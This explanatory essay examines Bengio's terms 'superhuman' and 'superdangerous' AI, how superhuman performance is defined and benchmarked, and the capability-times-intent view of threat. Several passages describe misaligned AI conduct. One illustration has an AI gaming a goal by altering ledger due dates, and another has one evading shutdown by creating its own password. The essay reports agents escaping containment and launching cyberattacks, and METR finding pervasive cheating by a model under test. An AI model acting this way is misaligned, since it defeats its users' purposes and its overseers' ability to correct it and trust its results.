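# Superhuman and superdangerous AI: what the two terms mean and why a threat does not require generality

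## The two definitions and the ideas they rest on

"Superhuman AI" and "superdangerous AI" are terms from the debate about whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Both definitions come from *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a blog post that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in June 2023. A superhuman AI is, roughly, one that is better than people at a great many things. A superdangerous AI is a superhuman AI that would seriously threaten humanity if it had the wrong goals. Bengio added that an AI need not be completely general, or better than people at everything, to be a threat.

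Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that is the basis of modern AI. He turned to the subject of catastrophe fairly late. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he describes a "pivot" after ChatGPT appeared, when he saw that the field was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. According to the FAQ, he had thought superhuman intelligence was 20 to 100 years away, and now thought it was 5 to 20 years away.

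Bengio wrote the post to clarify, first of all for himself, the arguments people kept putting to him, and he says he would have liked to be persuaded by one of them that there was nothing to worry about. Most of the post is a dialogue in which he answers a sceptic who sees no cause for concern about superdangerous AI. The sceptic asks 22 questions, and a 23rd in a postscript. Before the dialogue, Bengio invites readers to estimate four probabilities and introduces his definitions with the words "Below we call", which suggests they are working terms for this one document. He gave no list of tasks, pass mark or reference group of people, and an engineer would need all three to test a real system against the definitions.

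Bengio calls an AI superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". A superdangerous AI is a superhuman one that would be a "significant threat to humanity" if it were given goals that could lead to catastrophe when carried out. He counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, as well as mass death.

"Superhuman" describes a system's breadth, or how many tasks it does better than people. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is not superhuman in this sense, because it is better than people at only one task. The definition does not depend on the system's goals, on whether it can act by itself, or on whether anyone should fear it.

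"Superdangerous" is a conditional term, like "flammable". Petrol in a sealed can is flammable because it would burn if somebody lit it. Similarly, an AI whose goals are all harmless can be superdangerous if a catastrophic goal would make it a serious threat. The term therefore describes a system's power. How likely the system is to do harm also depends on the goals it has or might come to have.

In the remark about generality that follows, Bengio uses the word "threat" instead of either defined term. Generality is how evenly ability extends across kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. He says an AI can become a major threat without being "supremely intelligent or completely general", and can be a potential threat without surpassing humans on every task. He grants that greater intelligence over more domains increases the risk.

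Bengio's definition of superdangerous AI covers only superhuman systems. A system too narrow to count as superhuman therefore cannot be superdangerous, but it might still be a threat.

He uses "superdangerous" more loosely later in the post. In one answer, he writes that creating superhuman AIs carelessly may be like creating a new species, and that this "would turn them into superdangerous AIs". Under his formal definition, a superhuman AI with the right skills (he lists strategy, persuasion and hacking, among others) is already superdangerous before it acquires anything like a survival instinct. In that answer, he seems to mean AIs that have actually acquired bad goals. The inconsistency is small, but the formal definition is the better guide.

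### Tasks, goals and agents

The definitions depend on a few ordinary-looking words. A small firm that hands its unpaid invoices to an AI system can illustrate all of them.

A task is a piece of work whose result somebody can judge, such as adding up what a customer owes. A capability is something the system can do when someone directs it to and gives it the means. The firm's system may be able to write a threatening letter even though nobody at the firm has ever asked for one. A goal is an outcome the system works towards, in this case getting the invoices paid.

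Bengio treats an AI system's capabilities and goals as separately changeable. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that it is relatively easy to replace a system's beneficial goal, such as summarising a report, with a malicious one, such as producing disinformation, just by changing its instructions. The definition of "superdangerous" depends on this idea, because applying the definition means holding a system's abilities fixed while imagining different goals for it.

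An agent is a system that acts in its environment in pursuit of goals. The invoicing system is an agent if it sends a reminder and then telephones the customer when no money has come in after a week, but hardly one if it only drafts the reminder for the bookkeeper to send. Bengio's usual example in 2023 was Auto-GPT, software that turned ChatGPT from a program that answers questions into one that could act on the internet with no human in the loop.

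Affordances are the actions open to a system through its tools, its access and its contacts with people. The invoicing system has few affordances if it can only read the ledger, and many more once it has the password to the firm's bank account, even though its abilities are the same. The closest term in Bengio's testimony is "scope of actions", meaning the ability to affect the world and cause harm in spite of society's defences. He lists it as one of four factors that governments can influence, alongside access, misalignment and raw intellectual power.

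Misalignment is a mismatch between what people intend and what an AI system does. Suppose a business owner tells a system to reduce the number of overdue invoices, and it postpones the due dates in the ledger. Fewer invoices are then overdue, but the firm has collected no more money. Bengio compares the problem to writing a contract. Neither side can spell out every circumstance in advance, so one of them can follow the wording of the agreement and still defeat its purpose.

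Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a dishonest bookkeeper has it send fake invoices to pensioners. The system does what its user wants. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. An example is a system that keeps making payments after its owner cancels its password, because it has set up another one for itself.

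*Managing AI Risks* (2023), a consensus paper whose authors include Stuart Russell and Daniel Kahneman, likewise treats malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control as distinct dangers. Someone may type a catastrophic goal into a powerful system, or the system may arrive at one while working on a harmless instruction. Many harms involve neither malice nor loss of control. Bengio's example is a loan-approval algorithm that is biased against people of colour, which can happen without anyone intending harm and while the people in charge can still switch it off.

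### "Potentially rogue" AI

In May 2023, a month before the FAQ, Bengio defined a different term, "potentially rogue AI", in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. It means an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, perhaps endangering societies, the species or the biosphere. To explain autonomy, he defined an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, possibly as subgoals of ones that people gave it, and acts to achieve them.

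A system can be "rogue" or "superdangerous" without being the other. Take a program with enormous knowledge and skill that only answers questions. Bengio calls this an oracle, and in the FAQ he is quite confident that people could build a safe one, because it would have no agency, goals or interest in preserving itself. It is not potentially rogue, since it is not autonomous. But it may well be superdangerous if we are allowed to imagine it with catastrophic goals and the means to pursue them. That supposition is not far-fetched, since Bengio points out that it would not be hard to write a wrapper that turns an oracle into an autonomous agent.

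An autonomous program might be mediocre at most things but very good at breaking into power grids and spreading from one to the next. It could meet the definition of a potentially rogue AI without being superhuman, let alone superdangerous, because that definition does not require outperforming humans.

In the May post, Bengio mostly had stronger systems in mind. He argued that an autonomous, goal-directed "superintelligent" AI, meaning one smarter than humans across the board, is potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. By June he had reduced the required ability from "across the board" to "a vast array of tasks" and left autonomy out of the wording.

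| Term | Must it outdo humans? | Must it be autonomous? | Where goals come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent (May 2023) | Yes, across the board | No | Nowhere |
| Potentially rogue (May 2023) | Not stated | Yes | It pursues its own, if only as subgoals |
| Superhuman (June 2023) | Yes, on a vast array of tasks | No | Nowhere |
| Superdangerous (June 2023) | Yes, on a vast array of tasks | Not stated | We suppose catastrophic ones and ask what would follow |

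### How Bengio's terms have changed

The Senate testimony, given a month after the FAQ, defines superhuman AIs as systems that surpass human intelligence "in most cognitive tasks". This standard is somewhat different, because a system could surpass people in a vast array of tasks without surpassing them in most.

By 2024 Bengio was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, his sequel to the FAQ, uses both terms for an AI that can match or beat a human expert at "basically any cognitive task", excluding physical work. This is much more demanding than his 2023 wording, because it compares the AI with experts and covers nearly all cognitive tasks. He still held that an AI need not cover all human abilities to be an existential danger, and that matching the best humans at AI research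 would be enough.

In the same post, Bengio puts the idea behind "superdangerous" more plainly. He writes that the capabilities and intentions of such systems matter most. If they can kill humans and have that goal, the result could be highly dangerous unless people find a way to prevent it. The goal was a supposition in the FAQ, but here he presents both ability and intention as things to find out.

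In 2025 the emphasis moved to agents. Bengio and several colleagues published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build advanced AI that people can trust. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported Bengio's concern about machines with "preservation goals", but the word "hyperintelligent" comes from the headline and does not correspond to anything Bengio had defined.

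Bengio's statements of 2026 are mostly about behaviour already observed in AI systems. At the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that he chairs, he told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In September he wrote *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* about the causes of a run of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks. The post uses the terms agents, misalignment, goal-seeking systems and instrumental goals, which are stepping stones useful for almost any other aim, such as staying in operation. Bengio says that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism in which trial-and-error training produces a system that acts as though its aims were the things that earned rewards. His argument does not require the system to have experiences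 or humanlike intentions. A few days later he told AFP, in a story that The Straits Times ran as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, that autonomous action by such agents is the central threat.

The term "superdangerous" does not appear in these later statements. Perhaps a hypothetical about goals seemed less useful once there was evidence about the goals that AI systems appear to pursue, although Bengio has not given that as a reason.

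No one else seems to have adopted the word "superdangerous". It appears in the writer Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography only because the entry for Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* reproduces a passage from the post. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, quotes the definition of "superhuman" in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, calls it vague and attacks it at length, but never mentions "superdangerous". The idea itself is fairly common. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, opens with the worry that an AI with "super-human capacities" could use them for any goal, including goals that require destroying humanity, whether through misalignment or misuse. This is nearly the same as Bengio's conditional, though the paper doesn't give it a special name.

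The usual word in public debate is "superintelligence". In September 2026, CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, defined it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The definition came from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of such systems. An AI could fall well short of this definition and still be superdangerous in Bengio's sense, so replacing "superdangerous" with "superintelligent" would leave out the cases that his remark about generality was meant to cover.

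## Superhuman: better than which humans, at which tasks

Bengio's phrase "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Suppose a company announces that its program translates Portuguese better than humans. Nearly any program can beat the average person, who knows no Portuguese. Beating a competent bilingual is harder, and beating the best literary translator is much harder. Whether the claim is true also depends on whether the text is a menu or a novel, how much time each side gets, whether the human may use a dictionary, and how much it matters if the program turns one page in fifty into nonsense.

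Vallor's complaint that the definition is vague is therefore fair. Other writers have specified more of these details, but their standards differ so much that the same system can easily meet one and fall far short of another.

### Which humans

The least demanding comparison is with a typical adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, uses this standard to define AGI as AI with median human ability on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be far above the median in its stronger abilities by the time its weaker ones reach it, because current models already beat people in many respects.

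*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by performance and generality. It measures performance in percentiles of adults who already have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. "Superhuman" is the top performance level and means outperforming 100% of humans.

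| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
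| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue one level below "superhuman", even though it beat the reigning world chess champion in 1997. They call their placements approximate, but the example shows how much stricter "better than 100% of humans" is than "better than experts". Readers could take Bengio's definition to mean either.

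The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the best-known definition of the term, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition requires a large margin and a wide range of domains, but it also doesn't specify which humans. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 petition, the Statement on Superintelligence, specifies "all humans".

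Even "all humans" can mean either each person individually or everyone together. No individual can design and build an airliner, and a program that outperforms every aerospace engineer individually may still be far less capable than Boeing. Humanity's combined ability is partly theoretical, however, because people can use only as much of it as they manage to coordinate.

Genewein and colleagues use the collective reading to define artificial superintelligence. Their system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of that size is roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without some such limit, they could in principle build a superintelligence and count its solution as their own, so no AI could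 ever outdo them.

They also considered defining superintelligence as the point where a system working alone does virtually as well as the same system working with a large group of humans. They decided against it partly because it sets an even higher bar and partly because it could lead people to conclude wrongly that humans would then be obsolete. Somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile.

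No one is an expert in every field, so a system that merely equals the experts in each one has a range that no person has, even if it never beats a specialist at the specialist's own subject. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building AGI and superintelligence, gives "super-human" general-purpose AI as another name for a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. Genewein and colleagues concede that expert performance across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

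### Tasks, time, cost and tools

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the accompanying forecast, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

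A superhuman coder only has to match the best engineer in quality. Its speed and price make it superhuman, and both can change without its programs getting better or worse. The definition also leaves out deciding which experiments are worth running. A superhuman coder that could do nothing else would be superhuman in a specialised sense and would fall short of Bengio's "vast array".

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* uses "superhuman AI" for systems that are "at least as capable as any human" at nearly every task and much better at some. This definition is much stricter than Bengio's, which a system could satisfy by outperforming every expert at thousands of tasks, even if it failed at thousands of others.

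The words "at least as capable" matter because no machine could meet a rule that required it to be better than humans at every task. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better within the rules. AI Impacts gives fork design as a less contrived example. Most of a fork's value lies in having a handle with prongs on the end, so a machine could design new forks far faster than people without making forks much better. It is an open question how much room for improvement remains in important fields such as strategy.

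The comparison also depends on which tools the humans can use. A translator today might start from an AI draft, and a chess player could consult an engine. AI Impacts argues that the relevant comparison is with people who have the best available technology, including other AI systems, and says it is not clear that an AI's advantage would then be large. Morris and colleagues leave this question open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For instance, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

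Comparing a system with unaided people measures the system's own ability, while comparing it with people who have good tools shows what difference it would make to the world as it is. A program can outperform unaided people for years without ever outperforming people with good tools, if those people keep improving by adopting slightly weaker programs of the same kind.

| Definition | Humans compared | Tasks | Required margin |
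|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio: superhuman | Not stated | A vast array | Any |
| *Keep the Future Human*: super-human general-purpose AI | Experts | Roughly all intellectual tasks | None; expert level is enough |
| AI Impacts: superhuman | Any human | Approximately all | None on most tasks, substantial on some |
| Morris and colleagues: superhuman | All humans | One task if narrow, a wide range if general | Any |
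| *AI 2027*: superhuman coder | The best engineer at an AI company | Coding for AI research | None in quality; 30 times the speed |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | Not stated | Virtually all domains of interest | Great |
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant |
| Genewein and colleagues: artificial superintelligence | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all | Reliably better, in perhaps a tenth of the time |

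### Three systems and ten tasks

Even if everyone agrees on the humans, the tasks and the conditions, whether a system counts as superhuman can depend on how the results are combined into a single verdict.

Three hypothetical AI systems attempt ten tasks, each scored so that expert performance equals 1. System A scores 2 on seven tasks and 0.2 on the other three. System B scores 1.1 on all ten. System C scores 10 on one task and 0.2 on the other nine.

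| Rule for "superhuman" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score above 1 | Yes (1.46) | Yes (1.10) | Yes (1.18) |
| Above 1 on a majority of tasks | Yes (7 of 10) | Yes (10 of 10) | No (1 of 10) |
| Above 1 on every task | No | Yes | No |

C counts as superhuman under the mean because its one very high score outweighs its nine failures. By the same rule, a superb chess program that could barely read might count as superhuman. The mean also ranks C above B, although B beats the expert at every task and C does so at almost none.

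A mean also requires the scores to have a real unit, and they often don't. A score of 2 on translation could mean twice the speed or half the errors, and neither is obviously the same size of advantage as a 2 on chess. If we replace every score by its square root, each system still beats the expert on the same tasks, but the means become 1.12 for A, 1.05 for B and 0.72 for C, so C is no longer superhuman. The results of the two counting rules don't change, because they depend only on who did better on each task.

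Counting tasks also has a weakness, because the result depends on how someone divides them. Suppose C's one strong task is chess, and a tester splits it into ten tasks, such as openings, endgames and blitz. C now beats the expert on 10 of 19 tasks, a majority, without having improved at anything.

Comparing the systems with different humans can even reverse their ranking. Suppose the best person in the world scores 1.5 on every task. A still beats that person on seven tasks and C on one, but B, the only system that beat the expert on every task, doesn't beat the best person on any. B is the better choice for someone who wants steady work slightly above professional standard, and A is better for someone hoping for results that no human could produce.

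None of the three is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A and C fail in too many domains, and B's margin of a tenth is too small to count as "greatly" better. Genewein and colleagues base their own notion on a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. A single skill can hardly raise an average over so many tasks the way it raises C's mean over ten. However, nobody can compute the score for a real system, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum.

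The majority rule seems closest to the natural meaning of Bengio's definition, provided the tasks are numerous and varied. It still doesn't quite match his wording, because a system could beat people at ten thousand very different tasks, which is surely a vast array, yet fail the majority rule by losing at twenty thousand others.

### Breadth is not generality

Systems A and C differ in breadth, but counting tasks doesn't capture generality, meaning how evenly a system's ability is spread. Morris and colleagues recognise only two kinds of system, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent masters.

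That is still mostly a refined measure of breadth. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) instead measures generality in terms of difficulty. By this measure, a fully general agent handles every task up to some level of difficulty and fails at others only because they are too hard. An agent that solves very hard problems but fails at trivial ones has low generality.

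Their calculation starts from a curve, ψ(h), which gives the agent's average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at each difficulty h. Four quantities follow from it:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve.
- Moment: M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh, which grows when the successes lie at high difficulties.
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality: Γ = 1/S.

If an agent succeeds at every task up to difficulty 7 and fails at everything harder, its curve is a step. Its capability is then 7 and the moment is 24.5, so the spread is √(2 × 24.5 − 7²) = 0 and generality is infinite. If the agent instead fails some easier tasks and succeeds at some harder ones, the spread is larger and generality is lower.

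The metric can't be applied directly to the three-system example, because the example has scores above 1 and gives no task difficulties. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues deal with the problem of scale by using a reference agent as a pass mark, so the expert's score of 1 turns each result into a success or a failure. They would derive the difficulties from how a population of agents performs against the reference, and they recommend at least 20 agents and 20 tasks for this. The example has only three systems and ten tasks, so the difficulties below are purely assumed, with the ten tasks arranged in order of difficulty and each occupying one unit.

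| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if it fails the three hardest tasks | 7 | 0 | Infinite |
| A, if it fails the three easiest tasks | 7 | 6.48 | 0.15 |
| B, which passes every task | 10 | 0 | Infinite |
| C, if it passes only the easiest task | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| C, if it passes only the hardest task | 1 | 4.24 | 0.24 |

A has the same breadth in both of its rows, but it is as general as an agent can be in one and very lopsided in the other. C can be perfectly general and nearly useless, like a household assistant that does all the easy tasks, such as setting timers and reading out the weather, but none of the difficult ones. We can therefore use generality to judge a system's power only if we also know its capability.

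The paper's experiments show both patterns. When 48 people and 12 programs continued series of letters, two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed such progressions but failed at simple series that followed another pattern. Some people were uneven too. Of 496 people who worked through a set of mazes, about 13% did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. On one benchmark for simple learning programs, the machines were more general than people of similar capability.

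The metric depends heavily on how the tester measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers. A neural network was the most capable under one measure of difficulty, while a linear discriminant, a much simpler statistical method, was the most capable under another. The most general program also changed with the measure. No agreed scale of difficulty covers all tasks, although the researchers hope somebody may develop one.

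### Human baselines and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

The numbers so far have been hypothetical. Real tests often measure human performance less well than AI performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing cognitive abilities, finds that existing efforts don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies that supplied human baselines for AI evaluations. They found shortcomings in the methods and argued that comparisons with AI can't mean much until researchers collect baselines more rigorously and report them more fully.

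ARC-AGI-3 has one of the more careful human baselines. It is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games from ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs tests of general intelligence. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tested about 500 members of the public before the launch, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

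That last clause raises the standard, because a person who gave up on a level doesn't count towards its median. The comparison is therefore with a typical successful player, who may well be better than a typical adult but is far below the best player. Similarly, the statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't imply that each of the 500 solved them all.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, with two different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes on the state of the game, returns the model's moves and determines what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses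 long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW also corrected a comparison it had printed. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

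OpenAI had raised the matter in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI obviously benefits from the higher score, but its argument is reasonable. People playing the games don't lose their train of thought after every move, so a harness that removes a model's reasoning arguably puts it at a disadvantage that human players don't have.

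ARC Prize also has a good reason for keeping the Standard harness. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now holds that the two harnesses measure different things, and it will publish both results. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other. I expect most readers to lean towards the Provider Adapter for comparing a model with a person, since people use memory when they play.

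With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. By this measure, it outperformed typical successful players at working out unfamiliar games. Cost is harder to compare. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, but it estimates that electricity equivalent to the energy the brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game. These figures differ by a factor of about 19,000, so a claim that a model is cheaper than a person means little unless we know what the human cost includes.

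ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and run code. Astra wrote map readers, search programs and planners for particular games. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results in this setup as the performance of a model together with its tools.

### METR's three answers for one model

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Its tasks are mostly programming jobs that take people from minutes to a day. METR uses a model's successes and failures to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it is better than the people who do such tasks.

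Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and about 70 minutes at 80%. Both figures come from the same METR curve, which closely resembles the one that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use, with human time as the measure of difficulty. The gap between the two horizons means that the model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it fails at a fair number of short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones.

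The choice of tasks also matters. When METR (2026) changed its task suite and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models had not changed.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World reports the three results that METR obtained by treating the cheating in different ways:

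| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |

The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating also removed data from some of the longest tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

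An employer would probably prefer the 11.3-hour figure, because a program that fakes its test results hasn't done the job. Someone studying whether the model can get around obstacles might care more about the cheating, which can require considerable skill. But the 270-hour figure would be misleading even for that purpose, since finding a loophole in a long task may be much easier than doing the task.

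### When an amateur beats a superhuman program

By late 2022, Go programs had been beating the best human players for years. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, yet ordinary amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

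The amateur beats the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo playing normally beats the amateur. These results form a loop, so the three players can't be ranked by who outperforms whom. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues associate such loops with a lack of generality, because if two agents are both fully general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves.

Later tests suggest that the weakness could not be fixed quickly. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including further training against the attacks and a different neural network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. KataGo was superhuman against people who played in the usual way, but could be less than superhuman against someone who had studied its faults. A test that draws its tasks at random would show KataGo's usual strength but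 would probably miss those faults.

### The best systems of late 2026

No published evidence shows that any AI system outperforms humanity as a whole, or the army of coordinated experts that Genewein and colleagues describe. They treat artificial superintelligence as a future development and say that current models are not yet general enough to count even as median human-level AGI.

The answer is also no under the definitions that require superiority over every individual at nearly everything: Bostrom's, the Statement on Superintelligence's and AI Impacts', which is worded slightly less strictly. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them often lacks. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. By ARC Prize's definition, AGI only needs to be able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so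 a system that falls short of AGI is unlikely to be a superintelligence.

It is less certain whether any model is a superhuman coder in the sense of *AI 2027*. The measurements above are evidence against Claude Opus 4.6 being one, because a model that matches the best engineer on any coding task should be 80% reliable on tasks longer than about an hour. But stronger models have appeared since. When Metavert read METR's data on 6 October 2026, METR had logged no update to its time-horizons page since 8 May.

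In some fields, the best systems now produce work that very few people could. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Many of these results are developers' own reports, and they are successes from expensive runs. Without a failure rate, they are better evidence of what the systems can do at their best than of what they do reliably.

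Nobody can yet reliably judge whether an AI system is superhuman in the sense of beating experts at most cognitive tasks. That would require an agreed list of cognitive tasks and decent human baselines for each, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* found that existing efforts provide neither. The standard in Bengio's Senate testimony, superiority in "most cognitive tasks", has the same problem.

Bengio's wording in the FAQ is easier to meet. The best models of late 2026 very probably outperform typical adults without special tools on a vast array of tasks that a person could do at a computer, from mathematics and programming to working out an unfamiliar game. There is also a strong case that they outperform experts working in their own fields in parts of mathematics and programming, but whether those parts amount to a vast array of tasks depends on how finely one divides them.

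## Superdangerous: what the definition requires

Even if the best models of late 2026 are superhuman in Bengio's sense, they may not be superdangerous. His definition of "superdangerous" has four elements:

1. The system is superhuman.
2. We suppose that it has certain goals, whatever its real ones are.
3. Carrying out those goals could be catastrophic.
4. A system with its abilities and those goals would be a significant threat to humanity.

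An AI system with a catastrophic goal is not dangerous unless it is competent enough to achieve it. In 2023 somebody instructed an AI agent called Chaos-GPT to destroy humanity, but the program was far too incompetent to do so and posed no threat. Bengio mentions it in the FAQ as a joke with a serious point, which is that anyone could type such an instruction.

Being superdangerous is what philosophers call a disposition, like the flammability of petrol. It depends on what a thing would do under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise.

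A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a system is not superdangerous. A system may go ten years without an incident because its goals are harmless or its users are sensible, but it might still be able to threaten humanity if it had other goals. A bad record can be equally weak evidence that a system is superdangerous, because a system can do harm without having the power to threaten humanity, as in Bengio's example of a biased loan-approval algorithm.

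### Capability times intent

Military analysts were separating power from purpose long before anyone applied the distinction to AI. A common saying among them is that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, whose version was:

Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

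If either factor is zero, so is the product. A friendly country with a large army is no threat, and neither is a hostile country with no weapons. Singer was writing about disarmament, and he wanted to reduce capability by transferring weapons to United Nations custody. As Greenhough points out, the Cold War threat ended because the other factor changed when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Whether an AI is "superdangerous" depends on how large a threat it would pose if it had the worst possible intent. This is a reasonable way to think about a machine whose goals are hard to observe or easy to change. Defence planners often prepare similarly for what a rival could do, because a government can change its intentions faster than it can build an army.

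But Singer's formula is about perception. A nervous government can overestimate both factors and see a grave threat where there is none. Bengio's definition is about what the system could actually do, although people would still have to estimate that.

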